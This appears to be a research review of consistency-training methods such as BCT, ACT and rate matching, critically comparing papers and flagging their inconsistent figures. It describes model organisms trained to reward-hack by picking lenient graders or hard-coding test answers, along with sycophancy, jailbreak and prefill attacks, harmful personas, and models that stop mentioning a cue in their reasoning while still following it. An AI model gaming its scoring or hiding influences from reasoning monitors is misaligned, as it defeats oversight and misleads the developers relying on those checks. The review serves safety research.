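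A model could resist such a search and still keep most of what it learned from the harmful data. To check, researchers could fine-tune the original and repaired models on a small amount of bad advice about a new subject, such as law, and compare how soon each became broadly misaligned. If the repaired model became misaligned much sooner, that would suggest the persona had survived. Researchers could also measure the internal features linked to harmful personas while the inoculation prompt is present. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active even when there was too little bad data to produce any misaligned answers. If the prompt still activated a similar feature in a repaired model whose answers looked harmless, it would still be triggering the persona internally.

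## Consistency training applied to models that already misbehave

BCT could repair the inoculated models because those models gave good answers whenever the prompt contained no cue. If a model also misbehaves on plain prompts, training it to be consistent might spread the bad behaviour instead of removing it. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by teaching models to misbehave and then applying seven kinds of consistency training. ACT and BCT sharply reduced two of the four failures studied, including emergent misalignment, but on average made the models more sycophantic.

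### Three phases and seven methods

The experimenters first fine-tuned an open model on examples of one failure. This produced a model organism, a model trained to show a failure so that researchers can study it. They then had the organism answer new prompts and used a consistency method to turn its answers into training data. Finally, they fine-tuned the organism on that data and measured the failure again.

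They induced four failures:

- Emergent misalignment came from risky financial advice. The test was 56 open questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.
- Reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. The 24 test tasks included chances to choose a lenient grader or hard-code the answers to a software test.
- Sycophancy came from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors, in which the user offered the right answer and the assistant confirmed it. In the test, the user offered a wrong answer.
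- The spurious correlation came from restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with a good rating. The test reviews broke that link.

Before consistency training, average failure rates were 18.0% for emergent misalignment, 76.1% for reward hacking, 77.6% for sycophancy and 40.3% for the spurious correlation.

Five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were each trained with five random seeds, and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with one seed each. This gave 27 organisms per failure, or 108 in all. The paper reports 602 consistency-training runs, including 80 for ACT and BCT combined. Its tables list 80 for each method, which would bring the total to 682.

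The other five methods generate new training answers:

- Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one the model finds most probable.
- Diverse-Decoding produces three answers by different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-View Consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
- Self-Refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
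- Self-Rewarding has the model score its answer, then trains on the answer with the score in front.

### What ACT and BCT did

These are the average changes in failure rate, in percentage points, with the number of runs (out of 20) in which the rate fell:

| Failure | ACT: change | ACT: runs that fell | BCT: change | BCT: runs that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 |
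| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 20 | −48.5 | 19 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 6 | −13.2 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 2 | +10.0 | 7 |

Emergent misalignment started at an average of 18.0%, so both methods apparently nearly eliminated it. BCT's effect on sycophancy is less certain, because sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

Emergent misalignment fell more than one would expect from the method. BCT trains only the answers to wrapped prompts, but the 56 test questions had no wrapper. If an organism gives harmful answers to 18% of plain questions, the loss does not directly reduce that rate.

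One possible explanation is that the training damaged the models. After ACT and BCT, average accuracy on MMLU was 28% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After the five answer-generating methods, it was about 52%. A model this impaired by ACT or BCT may be unable to carry out a clever cheat, and the test for emergent misalignment discards incoherent answers. Africa and Mani acknowledge that ACT and BCT improved safety but reduced capability, but they don't work out how much of the improvement the lost capability might explain.

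The MMLU figures are unreliable. The average is 52% in one table but 33% when calculated from a second table, which seems to cover the same answer-generating runs sorted by model. The paper gives no scores for the organisms before consistency training, so some of the damage may have occurred in the first phase. BCT barely affected MMLU in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, so any damage is probably specific to these organisms or this implementation.

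The prompt pairs may also have helped. The organisms learned to give risky financial advice from questions that ended with the user saying they would accept significant risks, and the clean prompts left that sentence out. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can tie bad behaviour to such a cue. If that happened here, the clean answers were milder than the wrapped ones, so BCT had a partly sound reference.

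ACT's success is harder to explain. Irpan and colleagues match activations only over the ending that the two prompts share. In the example pairs for emergent misalignment and sycophancy, the prompts end in different words, so there is little more than the closing markers to match. If the code instead lined up tokens by position, it would have forced unrelated words to have similar activations, which might account for the low MMLU scores.

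### Why sycophancy rose here and fell in Gemma

In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, ACT and BCT made Gemma models less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute the opposite result in the organisms to how sycophantic the models were at the start. Gemma's clean answers were mostly free of sycophancy, and Irpan and colleagues also filtered their data for good clean answers. The organisms were already sycophantic, so their clean answers often contained the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove.

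The second worked example in the opening section shows the same risk, but the explanation doesn't fit the paper's example pair very well. In the clean prompt, the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and in the wrapped prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks if that is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so an organism that simply worked out the answer would give BCT a good reference, and sycophancy should have fallen.

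Ten passes over 20 examples may have taught the model organisms to confirm answers that no one had offered, or the training may have damaged their arithmetic. The judge could label an answer only as agreeing with the user or correcting the user, so it had to put muddled replies in one of those two categories. The clean answers would probably show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't quote any.

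The rise in sycophancy also depends heavily on the model. With the five answer-generating methods, it averaged 19.8 points in the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the instruction-tuned version, sycophancy changed by −0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that post-training protects against this failure, although that rests on one pair of models. (The main text also mentions the 70-billion-parameter pair, but the appendix gives figures only for the smaller one.)

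The answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by about 4 points on average across the five smaller models, and that one pretrained-only model accounts for nearly all of the increase. Given the two Llama figures, the other three models must have averaged an increase of less than half a point.

Africa and Mani put more weight on how often sycophancy fell. It fell in only 43 of 174 runs across all seven methods, and they describe the rest as amplification. But the rest includes any runs that didn't change, and a model that already agrees with every wrong answer can't become more sycophantic. The paper doesn't say how many runs were unchanged.

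Defences against unsafe personas normally start from an instruction-tuned model, so the change of −0.2 is the more relevant figure. It doesn't rule out harm from ACT and BCT, because the comparison left them out and the paper doesn't break down their increases of 18.8 and 10.0 points by model. ICML, which published the study, lists it as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*. That describes these results better than the claim in the paper's own title that consistency training can entrench misalignment.

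### When choosing the best answer makes a model worse

Some consistency methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani give a condition under which this makes the training data worse. For a given prompt, let η(s) be the probability that an answer is misaligned if its score is s:

η(s) = P( misaligned | score = s )

If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a randomly sampled one, and this risk never falls as the number of candidates k increases. If η never rises as the score rises, the reverse holds.

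The highest-scoring of k sampled answers scores at least as high as the first. Because the choice depends only on the scores, the chosen answer is misaligned with probability η(highest score), and the first with probability η(first score). If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as the first. This is true of every set of k answers, so it is also true on average. Adding another candidate can't lower the highest score, so the probability that the chosen answer is misaligned never falls as k grows.

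Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and 60% of the high-scoring answers are misaligned but only 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is then misaligned 40% of the time. With three candidates, at least one has a high score 7/8 of the time, so the chosen answer is misaligned with probability

7/8 × 0.60 + 1/8 × 0.20 = 0.55

If the 60% and 20% change places, the result is 0.25. If both are 40%, selection makes no difference.

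The main text of the paper goes slightly further than this, claiming that the risk strictly increases and that it does so only if higher scores go with more misalignment. The proof in the appendix supports neither claim. The risk stays the same when η is flat, and it can still increase when η dips in the middle.

The result also covers only the choice of training answers, not what the model learns from them. It assumes that the method samples candidates independently and in the same way, then picks one by score. Self-Confidence does this, but Self-Refinement, ACT and BCT do not.

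### Flat curves and a shift in the training data

Most of the η curves that Africa and Mani estimated from the organisms' answers were nearly flat. In one case, the misalignment rate ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten groups of answers ordered by score. Selection should therefore have had little effect, but some runs changed the organisms a great deal.

The clearest exception was reward hacking in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where the highest-scoring answers were the least misaligned. Under the paper's own proposition, this relationship predicts that selection would decrease reward hacking, although the paper interprets it as a sign of an increase. The answer-generating methods did lower reward hacking in that model, by an average of 14.9 points.

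They also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 on reward hacking in the pretrained-only Llama 3.1 8B. Even with one candidate, which leaves nothing to select, Self-Confidence reduced reward hacking by 17.1% and Self-Rewarding by 22.0%. Using more candidates seldom did better. Nearly every result in this test is close to a multiple of 2.4, which suggests that a single test answer could change a result by that much.

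Africa and Mani conclude from this that the main cause is a shift in the training data. Fine-tuning on a fair sample of a model's own answers should leave it roughly as it was, since the sample contains each kind of answer about as often as the model would give it. But consistency methods sample less randomly, ask for revisions or discard some answers, so the model learns from a distribution that differs from its own. They define the size of the shift as the KL divergence between the two distributions, but don't report its value for any method.

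Their other evidence comes from changing the source of the answers. Replacing half of an organism's answers with answers from another 8-billion-parameter model raised the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%. Using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model instead lowered the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. So the source of the answers seems to matter more than their quality. The two starting figures both describe the condition with nothing replaced, so the gap of more than 5 points between them gives some idea of the noise.

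The size of the reductions in these two experiments is also unclear. The paper reports a starting reward-hacking rate of 22.78%, which can't fall by 39 percentage points. The reductions may be relative, or the starting rate may be wrong, since another passage puts it at about 76% for the same model. If the reductions are relative and 22.78% is right, the 22.0% fall with one candidate is about 5 percentage points.

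### Training on the model's own greedy answers

A better test of the explanation removes the consistency method altogether. Africa and Mani had organisms answer each prompt once by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and fine-tuned them on the results. They also tested a common industry practice, in which a separately trained reward model picks the best of several answers. These are the average changes in percentage points:

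| Source of the training answers | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answers | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| Separate reward model | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

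(The figures for the five consistency methods cover the smaller models. Elsewhere, the paper gives −21.5 for Diverse-Decoding on reward hacking, apparently because it includes the two largest models.)

Three of the five consistency methods reduced reward hacking less than training on greedy answers did. This supports the view that much of the benefit comes from training on the model's own answers, whatever the method. That view doesn't explain the results for BCT, which reduced reward hacking by 34.4 points more than greedy training in matched runs.

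Africa and Mani infer that scoring, selection and refinement cause the rise in sycophancy, because greedy training did not increase it on average. The evidence that selection raises sycophancy is mixed. As the paper describes them, Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding don't choose between answers, yet they raised it most. Of the two consistency methods that do choose, one raised it and the other lowered it.

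The greedy control's average is more reassuring than its individual runs, since sycophancy fell in only 6 of 20. Results varied by 12 to 17 points between runs of the consistency methods, and only Multi-View Consistency differed significantly from greedy training (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

### Harmful requests after consistency training

The experimenters also ran StrongREJECT, which scores a model's compliance with forbidden requests from 0 to 1. The organisms averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

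The paper contradicts itself about what this increase in scores means. The main text and a figure caption treat lower scores as safer, so the increase means the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. An appendix passage treats higher scores as safer and describes the same increase as restored safety. The first reading is almost certainly right, because StrongREJECT measures harmful compliance, and the paper elsewhere credits post-training for the instruction-tuned Llama's low score.

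On that reading, the 46.5% of runs that the appendix presents as improving on both counts reduced the induced failure but increased compliance with harmful requests. A developer who measured only the induced failure would have missed the increase in compliance.

But the organisms could have scored 0.003 without being safe. StrongREJECT gives little credit to useless answers, and fine-tuning on a narrow task may have left the organisms unable to write useful ones. Consistency training could then have raised their scores by restoring some of that ability, without weakening any refusal. The original models' scores would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them. After consistency training, the models trained with ACT and BCT had the lowest averages, 0.050 and 0.015, which could reflect safer behaviour or the damage that their MMLU scores suggest.

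### Brittle and coherent failures

Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, so the starting rate can't explain why only one of them usually fell. Africa and Mani propose that reward hacking is brittle, meaning it takes many forms and changes when the prompt or sampling changes, while sycophancy is coherent. They found that reward-hacking answers varied widely, whereas sycophantic ones followed a fixed template of validation and praise.

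Suppose one organism cheats 60% of the time, in 20 different ways that each have a 3% probability, and gives the same honest answer the other 40%. Another agrees with the user 60% of the time, always in the same words, and corrects the user the other 40%. The most probable single answer is honest in the first case and sycophantic in the second. Training each organism on its most probable answer would therefore reduce cheating in the first but entrench sycophancy in the second.

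Greedy decoding comes close to picking the most probable answer, so by this reasoning the greedy control should have raised sycophancy, but on average it did not. Coherence may make a failure easier to entrench, but it doesn't seem to be enough to entrench one on its own.

The direct evidence for the distinction is that the KL divergence between answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This comparison doesn't measure how much one model's answers vary when its prompt changes. Problems about greatest common divisors also leave less room for variety than reward-hacking tasks, whether or not the model misbehaves.

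The paper doesn't report this measurement for emergent misalignment. It classifies emergent misalignment as brittle because consistency training reduced it, which makes the explanation partly circular. It also defines emergent misalignment as coherent misbehaviour when it introduces the term.

A further analysis in the paper suggests that deeply harmful behaviour may survive consistency training. The training lowered the rate of answers scoring below 20 out of 100 for alignment by 1.6 percentage points, and the rate of answers scoring below 40 by 6.7. Africa and Mani infer that it mostly removes borderline answers. But answers below 20 are a subset of those below 40, so the smaller fall in percentage points could still be a larger fall in proportion, and we cannot tell without the starting rates at each threshold.

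### Which kind an unsafe persona is

A persona can be coherent in only some respects. Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, the kind of data that Africa and Mani used. The model consistently described itself as misaligned. When the researchers showed it one of its own highly harmful answers beside an alternative, it identified its own as the more typical 99% of the time, but it did no better than chance with its harmless answers.

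The persona's behaviour was less consistent than its self-description. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 350 questions, and in every model they tested, the worst of the ten was harmful more often than a single answer was. So the same question could get a harmful answer in one run and a harmless one in the next. Consistency training on answers acts on this behaviour, so it might still easily suppress a persona that is stable only in how it describes itself.

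Costa and Vicente found that insecure-code models gave less stable answers in character, which also suggests brittleness, though their finding concerns assigned characters rather than the default one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls emergent misalignment "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied, but uses "brittle" in a different sense. The researchers suspect that the effect partly reflects features of the datasets and tests, and they recommend controlling for answer length. Even if the failure depends on such details during training, a model that has learned it could still give the same harmful answer every time.

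If a persona comes from the prompt, its coherence may hardly matter to whether BCT can remove it. Before BCT, Gautam and colleagues' model nearly always spoke as the harmful figure when given enough biographical facts. BCT still removed the persona, because the model continued to answer as the assistant when given the clean prompt.

The danger of entrenchment is greatest when fine-tuning has made the harmful persona the default and its answers change little with the prompt. Africa and Mani's organisms don't represent this case well, since they gave harmful answers to only 18% of the test questions on average. A suitable test would fine-tune an instruction-tuned model until most of its plain-prompt answers were harmful, then apply BCT without filtering the answers. If the persona became more frequent while MMLU accuracy held steady, that would be much better evidence of entrenchment than the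 rise in sycophancy.

Larger models might develop more coherent personas, but the results at 70 billion parameters were mixed. The answer-generating methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten runs, by an average of 22.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would explain the first result but not why emergent misalignment became easier to suppress. The ten runs for each failure came from only two organisms. Africa and Mani did not test ACT or BCT at this size. They also did not test any model trained to deliberately deceive its developers, though they expect such deception to be coherent.

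## Effects outside the failure the training was aimed at

Consistency training that targets one failure can also change how a model handles others. Gautam and colleagues reported that training Gemma 3 27B to stay calm made it much easier to jailbreak, although their appendix suggests the opposite. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* describes a less visible side effect, in which a model stops mentioning a cue that still influences its answers.

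### Three trained models and four tests

Gautam and colleagues compared the untrained model with three trained versions. They had trained one with MLPCT to resist a user's hints, one with BCT on jailbreaks and one with BCT on "frustration", the distressed replies that Gemma gives when a user rejects every answer. Gautam, Shah and colleagues, in *Two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, say they "cherry-picked" the strongest results for this comparison. Each version took four tests:

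- The sycophancy ratio starts from how much more often a model picks a wrong answer when the user suggests it. It divides that increase by the untrained model's increase, so 1 means no improvement.
- Jailbreak success is the attack success rate on ClearHarm.
- Frustration is a judge's average score for distress, from 0 to 10, over 20 rounds in which the user rejects the model's answers to a puzzle.
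- The prefill effect is the rise in compliance with harmful requests when an attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer.

Lower is better in every column:

| Training | Sycophancy ratio | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
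| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that training against one failure also reduces another when both need the same correction, but worsens it when they need opposite corrections. Training against jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, because the correction for both is to resist a misleading prompt. The correction for frustration is to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request, so training against frustration raised jailbreak success to 0.87.

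The jailbreak row doesn't fit this account well. Jailbreak training left jailbreak success at 0.51, so it can't have reduced sycophancy by teaching the model a firmer refusal. (BCT worked far better against jailbreaks in Irpan and colleagues' experiments with Gemini and Gemma.) Jailbreak training also cut frustration from 4.50 to 0.81, although refusing and staying engaged are supposed to be opposite corrections.

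Some of that drop probably comes from fine-tuning in general, since training on ordinary instructions lowered frustration to 3.20. The comparison also leaves out AttCT, the paper's most effective jailbreak defence for this model, which cut jailbreak success on ClearHarm from 0.49 to 0.24.

### Figures that conflict with the appendix

The 0.87 in the column of attack success rates is probably a refusal rate. The paper's appendix lists the same two numbers as the share of ClearHarm prompts the model refused, 0.49 before frustration training and 0.87 after. Shah's earlier blog post also reports them as refusal rates and presents the change as an improvement.

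The appendix is more detailed, giving the number of prompts (179) and a control trained on ordinary instructions, which refused 65% of them. If the appendix is right, frustration training reduced jailbreak success from about 51% to 13%, and the main example of harmful transfer is no longer valid.

The other example is frustration, which rose from 4.50 to 5.91 after MLPCT training on sycophancy. But MLPCT training on frustration itself raised the score to 5.87, and ACT and AttCT also raised it. A conflict between two corrections can't explain why training meant to reduce frustration increased it.

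Gautam and colleagues give a better explanation elsewhere in the paper. Frustration builds up over a whole conversation, but the clean prompt contains only the original question, so most of the conversation has no clean activations to match.

The sycophancy column also has problems. For MLPCT, the appendix gives a bias of 26.7 percentage points before training and 3.9 after, a ratio of 0.15. The table lists 0.04, which appears to be the 3.9 points entered without dividing by 26.7. For frustration training, the appendix shows the bias rising from 30.9 points to 33.0, a ratio of 1.07, but the table lists 0.94.

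The appendix has no figure to compare with the 0.42 for jailbreak training. If 0.42 is the bias after training divided by the bias before it, the training removed more than half of the bias. If it is another number that was not divided by the earlier bias, the bias rose to 42 points and the training made the model more sycophantic.

The table's prefill baseline of 0.52 is also doubtful. In the appendix, the untrained prefill effect is 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for Gemma 3 27B. Those figures come from a different set of harmful requests, so the table's match with the Llama figure may be a coincidence. But if the baseline were 0.36, the fall to 0.34 would be negligible.

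The frustration column is the only one where the untrained score and the score after frustration training both match the appendix, so the table is weak evidence for any general rule about transfer.

### Personas are missing from the table

None of the three models was trained on persona facts, and none of the four tests measures whether a model adopts a persona. Transfer is therefore unmeasured both from persona training to other failures and from sycophancy or jailbreak training to persona attacks. A separate test did give the frustration-trained models biographical facts, but the two published accounts of it differ on what happened when the facts came last.

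Measuring the missing transfer would take little extra work, because the models trained on facts about Hitler and Gandhi already exist and Gautam and colleagues could run the other four tests on them. The Gandhi model would be especially informative, because neither its training prompts nor its training answers involved refusing harmful requests. If it also became harder to jailbreak, BCT would have taught it something broader than ignoring biographies.

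In the frustration experiment, Shah observed that after many rejections, Gemma often stopped writing in the first person and called itself "this unit", which looks like drift into another persona. No single passage causes this drift, and rewriting the model's earlier answers to sound calm helped for only five to seven more rounds.

BCT worked much better, reducing the share of clearly distressed answers in the last round from 89% to zero on puzzles and from 62% to zero on ordinary requests. This is some evidence that BCT can prevent a persona that emerges gradually, provided the model answers well at the start of the conversation.

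A low distress score could also mean that the model had only stopped expressing distress. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026) cite training a model merely to stop voicing frustration as an example of bad training. Here, the model's behaviour changed as well as its wording. When the system prompt gave the model a command it could use to shut itself down, the untrained model used it in 42% to 47% of conversations, and the BCT model in at most 2%.

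### A shared path inside the model

Gautam and colleagues also examined what each method changes inside a model. They used the smaller Gemma 3 4B and 300 multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each method, they calculated the average shift in activations at the last token of the prompt:

Δ = mean over prompts x of [ h_trained(x) − h_untrained(x) ]

The shifts from ACT, AttCT and MLPCT resemble one another. BCT's shift is unrelated to them in the middle layers and partly opposite in deeper layers, with cosine similarities of −0.22 to −0.45. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did not produce the direction shared by the other three, so that direction isn't a general effect of further training.

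Three experiments tested whether these shifts affect behaviour or later activations:

- Adding one internal method's shift to the untrained model reproduced the later shifts of the other two much better than a random vector of the same length did.
- Adding any method's shift changed the model's preference between the correct and the suggested answer. Subtracting the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer removed nearly all of that effect.
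- Copying one activation from the ACT-trained model into the untrained one, at layer 26, corrected 78% of the answers that the untrained model got wrong and the trained one got right.

The experiment with added shifts is the best evidence for a shared path. A transformer's design nearly guarantees the subtraction result, because later layers receive information about the prompt only through the residual stream, so restoring that stream to its original state should restore the original answer. The copying result is also weaker evidence, because layer 26 is late in this network, when the model may have largely settled on an answer, and copying from early layers had little effect.

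A more basic problem with the contrast with BCT is that BCT barely worked on this model. On the same kind of question, the user's hint produced a bias of 52.0 points before training, 52.4 after BCT, and between 0.1 and 3.9 after the three internal methods. The shared direction may simply reflect resistance to the hint in Gemma, in which case any successful method might show it. Irpan and colleagues did reduce sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B with BCT, and they found that BCT affected activations differently from ACT. Repeating the analysis on a model where BCT works would show whether the difference in direction is real.

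The shared path can't yet be assumed to apply to personas. The analysis covers one small model, one kind of sycophancy and only the single token before a multiple-choice answer, whereas a persona shapes a whole reply. The three methods also had unequal results on the 44 personas, which is evidence against a shared path.

The closest evidence comes from jailbreak prompts, some of which used role-play, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had not had consistency training. Gautam and colleagues expected the models to comply when the added text drew attention away from the request. The added text did draw attention, but by about the same amount whether the models complied or refused. In a follow-up with one role-play prompt, activations in two of the three models predicted whether a given answer would comply. A similar comparison of answers in and out of character, before and after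 consistency training, would directly test whether the shared path applies to personas.

### How training can hide a cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs that something improper influenced the answer. For example, if a model writes that the user seems to favour option B and then chooses B, the user's preference may have influenced the choice.

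BCT discourages the model from mentioning a hint in its reasoning. It trains the model to respond to a hinted prompt with an answer saved from a prompt without the hint. The saved answer's reasoning never mentions a hint, so the loss penalises any mention of one, even in an answer that goes on to reject it. The model could end up hiding the hint while still following it, which Imran, Gupta, Elstner and Africa call obfuscation in the rate-matching paper.

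Imran and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The training prompts included someone else's argument for a wrong answer. The test used six kinds of cue, five of them absent from training, on very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers counted how often adding the cue switched the model's answer to the suggested one. In those cases, they measured how often the response contained text that would make no sense without the cue.

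BCT substantially reduced mentions of the cue in both models, both for the cue used in training and on average across the five new cues. A control trained only on clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the reduction.

Chance could explain part of the fall in mentions of the cue. The researchers sampled only one answer per question with the cue and one without, and the models got at most about a quarter of the questions right, so some answers must have switched at random. If BCT removed most of the cue's real influence, more of the remaining switches would be random, and the model would have less reason to mention the cue in those. But in GPT-OSS, mentions of the new cues fell even though BCT did not significantly reduce switching on them, so obfuscation is the better explanation there.

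### Matching rates instead of answers

Rate matching consistency training (RMCT), the alternative that Imran and colleagues propose, trains only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The model answers both versions of a question many times, and a classifier marks each answer T = 1 if it shows the behaviour and T = 0 if it doesn't. Each answer to the wrapped prompt then earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

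Here p is the rate of the behaviour on the wrapped prompt and p_ref is the rate on the clean one. Suppose the model chooses the suggested answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. An answer that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes answers that don't follow the hint more common until the two rates are equal and every reward is zero. These answers get the same +0.14 whether or not the model's reasoning discusses the hint.

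BCT reduced switching more than RMCT on the cue used in training. On the new cues, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but only RMCT reduced switching significantly on average in GPT-OSS. BCT made GPT-OSS more likely to follow one new cue, in which the conversation already contained a wrong answer attributed to the model.

RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue in either model. It did reduce GPT-OSS's mentions of the training cue, so rewarding only the outcome does not fully prevent such reductions. The reward can still discourage mentioning a cue if answers that mention it also tend to follow it.

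The method needs more computation than BCT. It used only 64 questions, but it sampled 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384 samples, compared with 4,096 training examples for BCT. The measure of mentions counts oblique references that a monitor might miss, so BCT may have harmed real monitoring less than the figures suggest.

### What rate matching could do for personas

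Imran and colleagues did not test personas, but their method suits some problems that BCT and PICL leave unsolved. For example, if T recorded only whether the model helped with a harmful request, the model could refuse in character without being penalized.

Rate matching also doesn't require a clean prompt as the reference. A developer could compare many versions of a request and use the lowest rate of harmful help among them as the target for all. In the opening section's second example, this would raise the refusal rate on plain requests towards the persona's higher rate, instead of lowering the persona's rate. The paper describes this option, but its experiments used only the clean prompt.

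The experiments with biographical facts scored the models' names and values but did not check whether the models' reasoning still acknowledged the facts. If BCT makes models less likely to mention persona cues in their reasoning, as it does with hints, a monitor would find it harder to notice when a persona still affects the answer.

In a blog post about the work, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) advise against adding consistency training to standard post-training yet. They argue that whatever pressure produced a failure is still there, so a model could learn to look consistent on the prompts developers train and test on while the failure continues on other prompts. For now, they recommend keeping a consistency-trained copy alongside the deployed model and investigating any test on which the two behave differently.
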